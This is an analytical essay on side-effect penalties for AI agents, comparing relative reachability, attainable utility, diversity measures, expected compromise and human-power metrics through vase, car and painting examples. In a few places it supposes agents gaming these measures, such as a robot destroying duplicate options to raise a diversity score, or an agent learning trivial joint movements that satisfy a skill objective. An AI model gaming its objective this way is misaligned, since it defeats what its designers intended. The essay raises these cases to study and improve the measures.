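Ecologists can measure diversity without a list of attributes. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (Leinster and Meckes, 2015) describes a measure that Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold introduced for communities of species. It uses the share $p_i$ of individuals that belong to species $i$ and the similarity $Z_{ij}$ between species $i$ and $j$, which ranges from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

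For each species, one first calculates its expected similarity to an individual chosen at random:

$$(Zp)_i = \sum_j Z_{ij} \, p_j$$

This number is high for a species that is common or resembles common ones, so Leinster and Meckes describe it as the species' ordinariness. Diversity is the reciprocal of average ordinariness:

$$D_q(p) = \left(\sum_{i:\, p_i > 0} p_i \, (Zp)_i^{\,q-1}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

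The order $q$ selects the kind of average and thereby the importance of rare species. At $q = 0$ a rare species counts for as much as a common one, and as $q$ grows the common species dominate. The formula doesn't work at $q = 1$, where one uses the limit instead. At $q = 2$ it becomes

$$D_2(p) = \frac{1}{\sum_{i,j} p_i \, Z_{ij} \, p_j}$$

which is the reciprocal of the expected similarity between two randomly chosen individuals. The result is an *effective number* of species. A community with a diversity of 32.8 is nearly as diverse as one with 33 equally common species that have nothing in common.

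A reachable set has no populations, so the designer has to decide what the shares should be. *Spread* (2012) measures the size of a set of points by giving every point the same share. This works badly for near-duplicates at order 2. Two options with nothing in common have a diversity of 2. If eight exact copies of one of them become available, nine of the ten options are identical, and the diversity falls to

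$$\frac{1}{0.9^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 1.22$$

The person has lost nothing, but the measure has dropped by almost 40 per cent. A robot rewarded for keeping the measure high could raise it from 1.22 back to 2 by destroying the eight copies.

At order 0, the same ten options have a diversity of 2, because the nine identical ones together contribute 1. But equal shares can give strange results at order 0 as well. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2025) places three points on a circle and uses the cosine of the angle between two points as their similarity. The second point is 1.1 radians from the first, and the third is 0.4 radians further on. Moving the second point onto the third leaves only two distinct points, which should lower diversity, but the measured diversity rises from 1.58 to 1.84 at order 0 and from 1.53 to 1.70 at order 2. It rises because the second point's move away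 from the first outweighs its becoming a duplicate of the third.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three axioms. Diversity should rise when any pairwise distance rises, adding a duplicate should increase diversity less than adding any non-duplicate, and small changes in distance should change diversity only slightly. None of the existing measures they examine satisfies all three. They construct two that do, but both are NP-hard to compute. Their axioms compare collections of the same size, so they don't determine how diversity should change when an agent makes some states unreachable. The axioms also don't cover submodular functions that aren't defined in terms of pairwise distances, including diversity functions built from attributes.

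### Choosing the shares that maximize diversity

Another way to choose the shares is to maximize diversity. Leinster and Meckes prove that if the similarities are symmetric, some choice of shares maximizes diversity for every $q$ at once, and the maximum is the same for every $q$. The similarities alone therefore determine the *maximum diversity* of a set.

In the example with eight copies, the maximum is 2, because the nine identical options can have a combined share of one half. With near-duplicates, the shares adjust more gradually. If a red car and a blue car have a similarity of 0.9 and neither resembles the train, the best shares are about 0.49 for the train and 0.26 for each car. The maximum diversity is then 2.05, slightly more than the 2 for the train and only one car.

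A new option can never lower the maximum, since its share can be zero. Many near-duplicates can't raise it much either. For $m$ options that all have a similarity of $r$ to one another, equal shares are best, and the maximum diversity is

$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

As $m$ grows, this approaches but never exceeds $1/r$. With a similarity of 0.9, the 98 heaps of shards have a maximum diversity of 1.11. If the free vase and the sealed vase have no similarity to each other or to the shards, the starting total is 3.11. Breaking the vase then loses 2, and sealing it loses 2.11. With normally distributed rewards and a correlation of 0.9, sealing lost three times as much as breaking.

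Maximum diversity is safer than the attribute penalty in this respect. Suppose the attribute penalty gives "broken" a weight of 1 and gives each arrangement of shards its own attribute with a weight of 0.01. The 98 heaps then have a total weight of 1.98. If someone describes the shards finely enough to distinguish 9,998 arrangements, the total rises to 100.98, and the heaps dominate the penalty again. To prevent this, the designer must reduce the individual weights whenever the description becomes finer.

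Meckes (2025), in *(BT) Diversity from (LC) Diversity*, reports a general limit of this kind. When similarity is $e^{-d}$ for an ordinary distance $d$, the maximum diversity of a union of sets is at most the sum of their separate maximums. So if an action makes a group of states unreachable, maximum diversity can't fall by more than the group's own maximum diversity, however many near-duplicates the group contains.

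One drawback of maximum diversity is that it isn't always submodular. Suppose an orange car has a similarity of 0.5 to both a red car and a yellow car, and the red and yellow cars have a similarity of 0 to each other. Adding the yellow car to the orange one raises maximum diversity from 1 to 4/3. Adding the yellow car to the red and orange cars raises it from 4/3 to 2, which is twice as large an increase. The three cars reach that maximum of 2 when red and yellow have shares of one half each and orange has a share of zero.

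The computation can also be slow. Leinster and Meckes's general method examines every subset of the options. It took a few seconds for 25 options on an ordinary laptop, but each further option doubles the number of subsets. Leinster and Meckes report strong evidence that no fast method exists for the general problem, though some kinds of similarity matrix allow much faster methods.

The measure also does not account for the importance of each option. If similarities range from 0 to 1, every option that resembles no other adds 1, whether it is an intact vase or a heap of ash.

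### Duplicates in the reference population

Expected compromise, the average dissimilarity between what a person wants and the nearest thing available, does allow for importance, because some wishes can be more likely than others. A version of it already exists in the side-effects literature. The variant of reachability in which Krakovna and colleagues give partial credit for similar states awards an agent $e^{-\delta(y,s)}$ for ending in state $y$ when the target is $s$, where $\delta$ is a distance between states. If chance plays no part, distance in time doesn't matter and the agent can stay in any state it reaches, this gives

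$$R(s_t; s) = \max_{y \in S} e^{-\delta(y, s)}$$

Let the dissimilarity between two states be $1 - e^{-\delta}$. Then $1 - R$ is the dissimilarity between the target and the nearest reachable state. Averaging $1 - R$ over all targets gives Gustafsson's expected compromise, with every state in the environment as the reference population. If the agent has only lost options, relative reachability with this partial credit equals the increase in expected compromise.

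The designer can now say that all heaps are identical, but sealing the vase still produces a larger expected compromise than breaking it. Say two heaps have a dissimilarity of 0 and every other pair of different states has a dissimilarity of 1. At the start the robot can reach every state, so the expected compromise is 0. After it breaks the vase, only a person who wanted the free vase or the sealed vase has to compromise, so the expected compromise is 2/100. After it seals the vase, anyone who wanted the free vase or one of the 98 heaps has to compromise, so the expected compromise is 99/100.

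These are the original penalties of 0.02 and 0.99. Similarity weighting lets the robot satisfy a wish for any heap with any other heap, but the reference population still includes the duplicate heaps, so they make up 98 of the 100 possible wishes.

To correct this, the designer can give each kind of outcome a probability of 1/3 and divide the heaps' third among the individual heaps. These weights failed when the robot threw the shards away, but they work when combined with similarity, because any heap now satisfies a wish for any other. A penalty of this type therefore needs both the weights, which stop a kind with many members from dominating, and similarity, which stops the loss of a few members from counting as the loss of the kind.

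The next table compares the penalties. In the last column, the vase is already broken, and the robot puts the shards in the bin that it can't empty. Measures that use similarity count heaps as identical.

| Penalty | Breaking the vase | Sealing the vase | Binning the shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| State weights, 1/3 for each kind | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
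| Attributes "free", "sealed" and "broken" | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Loss of maximum diversity, divided by 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Expected compromise, all 100 states equally likely | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Expected compromise, 1/3 for each kind | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

The owner would rather have a sealed vase than a broken one, so a tie between breaking and sealing is still not what she wants. Both remaining approaches can express this preference. In the attribute penalty, the designer can add the attribute "whole", which the free vase and the sealed vase share. With a weight of 1/4 for each of the four attributes, breaking the vase loses three of them, for a penalty of 0.75, while sealing it loses only "free" and "broken", for a penalty of 0.5. In expected compromise, the designer can reduce the dissimilarity between the free vase and the sealed one to 0.5. With a probability of 1/3 for each kind,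 the penalty for breaking stays at 0.67, but the penalty for sealing falls to 0.5.

To reduce computation, Krakovna and colleagues suggest computing relative reachability over a set of representative states. Choosing one free vase, one sealed vase and one heap would avoid the bias of a random sample, but it requires knowing the kinds of state beforehand.

### The room with 100 vases

Relative reachability gives a penalty of $1 - 2^{-k}$ for breaking $k$ of the 100 vases because it treats each exact arrangement of all the vases as a separate attribute.

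Suppose instead that there are 100 attributes of the form "vase $i$ is whole", each with a weight of 1/100. When the robot breaks vase 7, it can no longer reach any state with the attribute "vase 7 is whole", but it can still reach states with each of the other 99 attributes. Breaking $k$ vases therefore has a penalty of $k/100$, and the hundredth vase adds as much to the penalty as the first. With a scaling factor of 1,000, each broken vase adds 10 points. Describing the shards in more detail doesn't change the penalty, since no attribute depends on them.

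Another possibility is a single attribute, "some vase is whole", with a weight of 1. The robot can then break 99 vases without penalty, and breaking the last one incurs the maximum penalty. This would be right if the vases were interchangeable and the owner never needed more than one.

| Vases broken | Relative reachability | "Vase $i$ is whole" | "Some vase is whole" | Half the weight on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
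| 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 99 | 1.000 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.495 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In an intermediate case, the owner sometimes needs up to five vases at once but doesn't mind which. The attributes can then be "at least one vase is whole", "at least two vases are whole" and so on up to five, each with a weight of 0.2. Breaking the first 95 vases adds no penalty, and breaking each of the last five adds 0.2. All these rules count the same vases as broken and differ only in how well one whole vase can replace another, which depends on the owner's needs rather than on the vases.

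The formula calculates the reachability of each attribute separately, so it can miss the loss of a combination. Suppose the robot is packing two of the vases for a journey and throws away half of the padding. It can now deliver either vase whole, but not both. "Vase 1 arrives whole" and "vase 2 arrives whole" are each still reachable, so the penalty is zero. Sher discusses a similar case with political freedom, where being able to oppose the government without punishment is worth more than having one option that opposes it and another that avoids punishment. He gives the combination its own attribute, weighted by the extra value of having both together. The designer could do the same with "vases 1 and 2 both arrive whole", but covering every combination of 100 vases would take 4,950 attributes for the pairs and 161,700 for the groups of three alone.

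Expected compromise also penalizes every breakage equally. Suppose the distance between two states is the share of vases that are whole in one and broken in the other, and every combination of whole and broken vases is equally likely. For each of the $k$ vases the robot has broken, there is a one-half chance that a person wanted it whole, so the expected compromise is $k/200$. If each broken vase can lie in 98 arrangements and all the resulting states are equally likely, that chance drops to 1/99 and the expected compromise falls to $k/9900$, about one-fiftieth as much. The duplicates affect the penalty through the reference population here too, although they no longer make it level off.

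Maximum diversity isn't affected by the number of identical arrangements of shards. Suppose the similarity between two states is multiplied by $r$ for each vase that is whole in one and broken in the other. A vase whose condition the robot can still choose then multiplies the maximum diversity by $2/(1+r)$, so breaking $k$ vases loses the following proportion of it:

$$1 - \left(\frac{1+r}{2}\right)^k$$

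At $r = 0$ this is relative reachability. At $r = 0.9$ the first breakage adds 0.05 to the penalty and ten add 0.40 in total, so the penalty still levels off, but much later. Taking the logarithm of maximum diversity before comparing the two sets removes this effect, because each breakage then subtracts the same amount from the logarithm, so the hundredth broken vase adds as much to the penalty as the first. Meckes and his co-authors use this logarithm in much of their work for mathematical reasons, and call it complexity.

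### Outcomes that depend on chance

So far the agent could either reach an attribute or not. Often it has only some chance of reaching it, and other people's behaviour may affect that chance. Sher's paper extends diversity functions to this case, using the example of a bicycle owned by a community. If someone else is using it a third of the time, a person who wants to ride to the lake has to choose between staying and a lottery that takes her there with probability 2/3, rather than between staying and a certain trip.

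Sher treats "medical care with probability at least 50 per cent" and "medical care with probability at least 75 per cent" as separate attributes, and likewise for every other probability. A set of lotteries has such an attribute if at least one lottery in it meets the requirement. He assumes that each increase in probability is worth the same, so if the best available lottery gives a 60 per cent chance of medical care, the person gets 60 per cent of its weight. When every requirement concerns a single attribute in this way, the value of a set of lotteries $M$ is

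$$v(M) = \sum_A \lambda_A \max_{\beta \in M} \beta(A)$$

where $\beta(A)$ is the probability that lottery $\beta$ leads to an outcome with attribute $A$. Sher's full model also allows weighted averages of several attributes.

This fits the attribute penalty unchanged. Each of the robot's policies produces a lottery over outcomes, and the highest probability with which any policy reaches $A$ is the undiscounted reachability $R(s; A)$. The formula for the joint diversity of both sets also still holds, because subtracting the current probability from the larger of the two gives the loss, or zero if there is no loss.

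Suppose a delivery robot borrows the shared bicycle so often that the chance of the bicycle being missing rises from 1/6 to 1/3. The best chance of reaching the lake then falls from 5/6 to 2/3, so the robot loses 1/6 of the weight of "someone can ride to the lake", even though the bicycle is undamaged. Small risks also add up. If the robot reduces the best chance of keeping each of the 100 vases whole from 1 to 0.99, the penalty with the attributes "vase $i$ is whole" is 0.01, the same as for certainly breaking one vase.

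The measure also distinguishes a choice from a random draw. Suppose a traveller could take either the train or the red car, and a robot changes the booking so that a coin toss decides. With weights of 10 for "train", 9 for "car" and 1 for "red", the diversity falls from 20 to 10, because each attribute now has a probability of one half. An attribute that both vehicles share, such as "gets to work", would keep its full weight, so the robot would be penalised only for removing the traveller's choice.

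In Nehring and Puppe's conservation problems, chance determines the set of options, whereas in Sher's model the person first chooses an option and chance then determines the outcome. The order can matter a lot, as it did when Kamala had to buy a cinema ticket before she knew her mood.

Sher assumes that equal increases in probability are worth the same, which is open to question. Under this assumption, raising the chance of medical care from 0 to 10 per cent is as valuable as raising it from 90 to 100 per cent, but many patients would care more about being certain. A designer could make the weight depend on the probability. However, Sher proves that his version is equivalent to valuing a set of options by the expected utility of the best one when preferences are unknown, and a penalty with varying weights would generally lose that justification.

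## Where judgments of similarity come from

All of these penalties take similarities or attribute weights as given. A designer could write them by hand, derive them from how the environment works, train a neural network to produce them, or ask people for them. Researchers have tried most of these methods, though usually not for penalizing side effects.

### Features chosen by the designer

The most direct method is to describe each state by a list of features and add up the weights of the features in which two states differ. For example, a weight of 9 for vehicle type and 1 for colour gives the distances used earlier for the train and the two cars.

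Listing features takes much less work than listing every possible mishap, because one feature, such as "the vase is whole", can cover many mishaps.

Krakovna and colleagues discuss two feature-based methods. Shun Zhang and co-authors let the agent change some features freely and ask a supervisor about the others. Rohin Shah and co-authors have the agent infer from its starting state which features people care about. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) explains the reasoning: if a room contains intact vases, the people who use it must have deliberately avoided them, so the agent should too. Krakovna and colleagues find both methods promising but not general, since each needs someone to define the features beforehand. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) teaches agents to control particular state variables with few side effects on the rest, and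 it also needs someone to define the features beforehand.

A feature the designer forgets has a weight of zero. Suppose the feature list for a household robot includes where the fish tank stands and whether the glass is cracked, but not the temperature of the water. The robot can then unplug the tank's heater to plug in the vacuum cleaner without penalty.

### Travel time between states

A designer can avoid writing a list by measuring how long it takes to get from one state to another. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, treat states as points in a network and possible transitions as links. They use the network to calculate coordinates for each state, so that the straight-line distance between two states is proportional to the square root of their *average commute time*. The commute time is the average number of steps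 an agent moving at random takes to get from one state to the other and back.

In a corridor of five squares, for example, the average commute time is 8 steps between neighbouring squares and 32 steps between the two ends. If distance is the square root of commute time, the ends are twice as far apart as neighbours.

The researchers tested these coordinates in four mazes, where the state was the agent's position. The distance to the goal fell steadily as the agent approached it, whereas with an older version of the coordinates it sometimes grew. When the researchers used the distance as an extra reward, agents reached the same performance in fewer than half as many training steps. But the mazes contained nothing that could break, and the agent could always go back the way it came.

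Travel time is a poor guide to similarity where some changes are irreversible. Suppose a robot can break a vase but, unlike the robot in the earlier example, can't rearrange the shards. It can never turn one pattern of shards into another, so the commute time between any two patterns is infinite, just as it is between a whole vase and a broken one. By contrast, a locked door and an unlocked door are one step apart for a robot with a key, but the difference matters a great deal to someone standing outside.

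It also matters when the designer measures travel times. Suppose she measures them before the robot acts and gives states one step apart a similarity of 0.99. If the robot then locks the door and snaps the key in the lock, the family can't get in. But every state with the door unlocked still has a similarity of 0.99 to one with the door locked, so the penalty for losing the unlocked states is at most 0.01.

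Measuring travel times after the action catches the snapped key, but then they add nothing to ordinary reachability. Let $N(s, x)$ be the number of steps on the fastest route from $s$ to $x$ in a world without chance. Suppose an agent whose target is $x$ gets partial credit of $\gamma_r^{N(y,x)}$ for reaching $y$ instead. Getting to $y$ takes $N(s,y)$ steps, so the best discounted credit is

$$\max_y \; \gamma_r^{N(s,y)} \, \gamma_r^{N(y,x)} = \gamma_r^{N(s,x)} = R(s; x)$$

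The first equality holds because a route through $y$ can't be faster than the fastest route, and the agent can always choose $y = x$. Partial credit based on travel time therefore leaves every reachability unchanged. The same is true if the credit depends on commute time, which is never shorter than the one-way trip. The square root in Wang and colleagues' distance makes the result inexact there, but their distance between two shard patterns would still be infinite.

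### Attainable utility in SafeLife

Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states to reduce computation. The agent could find these states itself by learning a set of policies that each lead to a distinct state, but someone still has to decide how different two states must be to justify separate policies.

Turner and colleagues used a neural network to reduce the problem much further. They worked with SafeLife, a set of environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent moves through a large grid, creating and destroying cells. According to *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the environments, reachability and attainable utility penalties needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds like these. Earlier tests of attainable utility used gridworlds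 with dozens of states, whereas SafeLife has billions.

The method has three stages:

1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps while the researchers collect pictures of what it sees. They use the pictures to train an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses each picture and then tries to reconstruct it. This one compresses each picture to a single number.
2. That number becomes the only auxiliary reward. For a million steps, a second network learns how much of this reward the agent can obtain after each action.
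3. The agent learns its real task for another 3.9 million steps, with an attainable utility penalty based on this one reward.

The autoencoder was trained without any indication of which cells matter, whereas SafeLife scores side effects using only the green cells. The score measures how far these cells would have to move to turn their final arrangement into the one they would have had without the agent. The next table compares the penalized agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

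| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building grey patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Building grey patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building grey patterns while yellow cells keep appearing | 39% | 11% higher |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same |

For comparison, Turner and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. This amounts to a list of features with equal weights. The penalty reduced side effects well in the three tasks without new yellow cells, though the agent earned less reward. When yellow cells kept appearing, the agent usually wandered and earned nothing.

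These results are the best evidence that attainable utility can work outside tiny gridworlds, but they provide little evidence about whether the autoencoder's number is a good measure of similarity. The researchers also tried an untrained alternative, a random weighted sum of the pixels in a low-resolution picture. This cut side effects by 48 per cent on the task with yellow cells but helped only slightly on the other tasks, so the autoencoder seems to add something useful.

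One auxiliary reward also worked better than four or eight, which surprised the researchers because the small gridworlds had needed about five. They suggested, much as they had for the gridworlds, that destroying patterns interferes with almost any goal, so one auxiliary reward is enough to detect it. Rewards based on longer encodings were also harder to learn, which may have made the penalty less accurate.

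Turner and colleagues tested agents on the environments used to train them, and side effects tended to increase with the number of environments. Raising the penalty's final strength to five times the default made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made the agent stop moving.

### Skill discovery and tiny differences

Choosing representative states is closely related to *skill discovery*, in which researchers train an agent without any task reward to learn varied behaviours, called skills. A common method maximizes the *mutual information* between the skill the agent follows and the states it visits. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much the state reveals about the skill. If each of four equally likely skills always leads to its own end state, the end state identifies the skill, and the mutual information is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits.

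*Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) points out that tiny differences between states can completely satisfy this method. The standard example is Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Four skills that bend one joint to slightly different angles score 2 bits, the same as four skills that run to the four corners of a field. Bending a joint is easier to learn, so the agent tends to learn that. A penalty that used the resulting end states as its representative states would protect the robot's ability to bend its leg and almost nothing else.

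Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, build distance into the objective. They replace the usual formula for mutual information with one based on the Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far apart the states are. In practice, the agent's reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$\big(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\big)^{\top} z, \qquad \text{where } \|\phi(s) - \phi(s')\| \leq 1 \text{ for neighbouring states}$$

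The network $\phi$ maps each state to a point in a small abstract space, and $z$ is the direction assigned to the current skill. The agent earns reward by moving as far as possible in that direction. The constraint ensures that one step in the environment moves the point by at most 1, so only states that take many steps to reach can be far away.

If two equally likely skills, $z = 1$ and $z = -1$, end in states $D$ steps apart, their average total reward is at most $D/2$. Two joint angles one step apart therefore score at most 0.5, while two places 20 steps apart can score 10, even though the mutual information is 1 bit in both cases.

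Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments. METRA was the only method that learned to move both a four-legged robot and a humanoid in various directions using only camera images. Methods that tried to visit every state also did badly, even in the Ant environment, because the agent can keep finding new combinations of joint positions without travelling anywhere. Near-duplicate states thus cause the same problem for an agent that seeks new states as for a penalty that counts lost states.

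METRA's distances would still be unsuitable for a side-effect penalty. Park and colleagues point out that the distance between two points is the same in both directions, so it can't exceed the shorter of the two travel times. Breaking a vase takes one step and mending it is impossible, so a whole vase and a broken one are at most 1 apart. Two patterns of shards that are each one step from the whole vase are at most 2 apart. Under average commute time, all these distances are infinite. Park and colleagues suggest using a distance that can differ by direction, but leave this to future work.

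Travel time also reveals little about activities that end where they began. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) reports that METRA's reward falls to zero for repetitive motions because their start and end points are the same. The contrast between distance and information may be less sharp than it seems. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), a later analysis by Zheng and co-authors interpreted METRA itself as a form of mutual-information skill learning.

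Other distances reflect different judgments of similarity. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) learns a distance that magnifies changes the agent finds hard to make, such as moving an object, and shrinks easy ones, such as bending a joint. This helps the agent find useful skills, but it can give too little weight to harmful changes that are easy to make, such as breaking a vase by dropping it. *COLLIE* (2026) describes methods that use human guidance. One uses a trained classifier's output as the distance, and others direct the agent towards regions that people prefer. Such guidance would be unnecessary if a general-purpose distance reliably captured the differences people care about.

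### Empowerment and human power

*Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and the resulting state. When each action has only one possible outcome, it equals $\log_2 k$, where $k$ is the number of outcomes the agent can produce and tell apart. Empowerment therefore counts outcomes on a log scale, and the agent's sensors determine which outcomes count as different.

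In the environment with one free vase, one sealed vase and 98 heaps of shards, a change of camera changes the result completely:

| What the camera can tell apart | At the start | After breaking | After sealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 states | 6.64 bits | 6.61 bits | 0 bits |
| Only "free", "sealed" and "broken" | 1.58 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

With the sharp camera, breaking the vase costs 0.03 bits and sealing it costs 6.64. With the blurred one, each costs 1.58.

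An unreliable sensor can also represent partial similarity. Suppose a camera always recognizes a train but mistakes a red car for a blue one, or the reverse, a quarter of the time. A choice between the train and a car is worth 1 bit, while a choice between the two cars is worth only about 0.19 bits. But a camera may confuse things that people consider very different. Clean air and air full of carbon monoxide look identical, so a measure based on the camera would show no loss if a robot made the air in a house permanently poisonous.

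Recent work applies the idea to people instead of agents. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that empowerment has no clear connection with a person's ability to attain goals. They represent a goal as a set of states in which a person would have what she wants. Let $C_g$ be the probability that she attains goal $g$, reduced for delay. Her power is

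$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

where $\zeta$ is greater than 1, so that reliable access to a few goals is worth more than a small chance of many. If she can attain any of $k$ goals for certain, her power is $\log_2 k$ bits.

This is again a count, partly because of an axiom called *neutrality*, under which power depends only on how attainable the goals are and not on which goals they are. As in Pattanaik and Xu's theorem, axioms that disregard the differences between options lead to counting them. But a goal here is a set of states, just like an attribute in Nehring and Puppe's model, so the designer can express similarity by choosing the list of goals. Suppose a robot does whatever the owner of a vase asks, and delay doesn't matter. If her possible goals are "free", "sealed", "broken" and "whole", she begins with $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If the robot breaks the vase, only "broken" is left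 and she loses both bits. If it seals the vase, "sealed" and "whole" are left and she loses one bit, so breaking ranks as worse than sealing, which matches her own ranking.

Heitzig and Potham also consider people who make mistakes. In their model, a person with more options picks the wrong one more often, so her power eventually falls as options are added. Her power is greatest with about $(e^{\beta_h} - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$ options, where $\beta_h$ measures how reliably she chooses. With $\beta_h = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, this is about 19. In this calculation every option has its own goal, so picking the wrong shade of red is as complete a failure as ending up with a train.

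Heitzig and Potham's work is theoretical, and they leave experiments to a later paper. They warn that choosing the world model's level of detail or the list of goals badly could lead to wishful thinking about how much power people have.

### Weights learned from people

Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving weights to single states. A designer could learn these weights with existing methods, in which people typically compare examples of an agent's behaviour and a network learns to predict their choices, but Krakovna and colleagues didn't try this. They also doubt whether an agent could learn a general rule against side effects purely from human oversight, because success would depend on how varied the training situations were and how well the agent generalized from them. They expect a built-in penalty to be more reliable, and think combining it with feedback could reduce how much feedback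 is needed.

Similarity judgments require more feedback than weights for single states because they concern pairs of states. A hundred states make 4,950 pairs. Adding a paperclip that can lie in any of a hundred places makes 10,000 states and about 50 million pairs. People could rate only a small sample of these, and a network would have to predict the rest.

The choice of question also matters. Suppose a commuter values the train at 10 and the car at 0 on half of all days, and the reverse on the other half. Her average value for each is 5, the same as if both were always worth 5 to her. If asked which she prefers overall, she would report no preference, which would suggest that one can replace the other, although only one is useful to her on any given day. To learn similarity, a designer has to ask how different two outcomes are, or record how people's valuations change from one occasion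 to another.

None of the experiments described here compares a counting penalty with a similarity-weighted one in the same environment. Krakovna and colleagues gave every state equal weight in their tests of relative reachability. The SafeLife tests compared an attainable utility penalty with two alternatives, no penalty and a penalty on changed cells. Unless such a comparison exists elsewhere, the case for similarity weighting rests on worked examples rather than on how trained agents behave.

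### The objection that descriptions contain values

Some researchers object that no side-effect penalty can work without a description of the world that already reflects human values. Any computer that does useful work gives off heat and disturbs the air, which eventually changes the weather and when people meet. If the penalty counted all these changes, a broken vase would barely affect the total. To leave them out, a designer needs a description close to the one people use to judge outcomes. Critics add that a designer who had such a description could teach the agent human values directly and wouldn't need a penalty.

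The first part of this objection is convincing, but its conclusion is too strong. Judging how different two outcomes are takes less knowledge than judging how good they are. A person can say that a whole vase is very different from a broken one without deciding how much the vase is worth. A penalty that depends on values could still be useful if the similarity judgments it needs were easier to collect than a complete account of what people want.

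Defenders of attainable utility instead reply that their penalty needs no description of states, because it compares how well the agent could pursue various rewards, and those rewards can depend directly on what its sensors report. In one of their examples, a robot can paint part of a wall yellow now or never, and can wreck its surroundings at any time. Relative reachability may penalize painting more heavily than wrecking. To use invented numbers, suppose a room has one intact arrangement and 99 wrecked ones, each with the wall white or yellow, for 200 states in total. The paint is permanent, and the robot can turn any wreck into any other but can't repair the room. If it does nothing, it can still reach the 100 states with a white wall. Painting makes all 100 unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5, while wrecking the room makes one unreachable, for a penalty of 0.005.

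Attainable utility gives a better answer only if its rewards already ignore the right details. The next table gives the average change in the best attainable reward, with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1:

| Rewards | Painting the wall | Wrecking the room |
|---|---|---|
| Independent for each of the 200 states | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| One for "intact" and one for "wrecked", whatever the wall's colour | 0 | 0.17 |

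With independent rewards, the penalty for painting is about a hundred times the penalty for wrecking, as it is under relative reachability. The second row shows the result the defenders want because someone has decided that the wall's colour and the arrangement of the wreckage don't matter.

Basing rewards on sensor readings only moves this decision to the sensor. Take a reward that is a random weighted sum of pixels, like the untrained one in the SafeLife tests. If the weights $w_i$ are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between the rewards for two pictures $x$ and $y$ has variance

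$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i - \sum_i w_i y_i\Big) = \sigma^2 \sum_i (x_i - y_i)^2$$

Two states therefore tend to get similar rewards when their pictures have similar pixels. By this standard, a car changes very little when someone cuts its brake line and a lot when someone repaints it.

Attainable utility has an advantage for very large effects, such as the agent gaining or losing a lot of power, because these change how much reward the agent can attain even when the reward functions are arbitrary. For smaller effects, such as a broken vase, the choice of reward functions matters as much as the choice of similarity measure.

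Measures of human power face the same problem. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) tries to avoid questions of meaning by considering people's ability to bring about any condition they might want. Taken literally, this makes every non-empty set of states a goal. In the example with the glass case, the owner then begins with almost exactly 100 bits of power. She loses 1 bit if the vase is sealed and about $3 \times 10^{-30}$ bits if it is broken. Giving all conceivable goals equal weight reduces the measure to counting states, as equal attribute weights did.

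### A funeral director's car and a copied painting

People also disagree about similarity. To most drivers a black car and a white car are near-duplicates, but a funeral director may need a black one. Suppose 95 people out of 100 value any car at 10, and the other five are funeral directors who value black cars at 10 and all others at 0. If a robot destroys every black car and leaves the white ones, the average loss is 0.5. If it destroys every car, the average loss is 10. A penalty based on the average loss would be one-twentieth as large in the first case, although the funeral directors lose the same amount in both.

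A robot with one owner can use its owner's judgments. For a robot that affects many people, Heitzig and Potham's approach is more promising than averaging, because it calculates each person's power from that person's goals before combining the results. The combining formula gives extra weight to people with little power. At one setting of its parameters, if eight people have 1 bit each and one of them loses it, no gain to the other seven can make up for the loss. But this helps the funeral directors only if someone has included "a black car" in their lists of goals.

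With a painting and a perfect replica, the methods disagree even when everyone involved wants the original:

| Source of similarity | Black car and white car | Original and replica |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's features | Depends on whether colour is on the list | Depends on whether authorship is on the list |
| Travel time | One respray apart | Infinitely far apart |
| Camera images | Very different | Identical |
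| People's ratings of photographs | Depends on who does the rating | Identical |

Suppose a robot burns the original and hangs the replica in its place. Travel time gives the right answer here, because nothing can turn the replica into the original. But it reflects only that the change is irreversible, which is also why it gives the wrong answer about shards. A penalty based on camera images would be zero, as would one learned from people who saw only photographs.

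People who know which canvas is the original and which is the copy may still disagree about whether swapping them matters. A museum would consider the original irreplaceable, while a hotel that bought the picture for decoration might not mind the swap. Like the grandmother's vase, the museum's painting needs an attribute of its own. The robot also has to keep track of where the original is, because a photograph of the wall won't show the difference.
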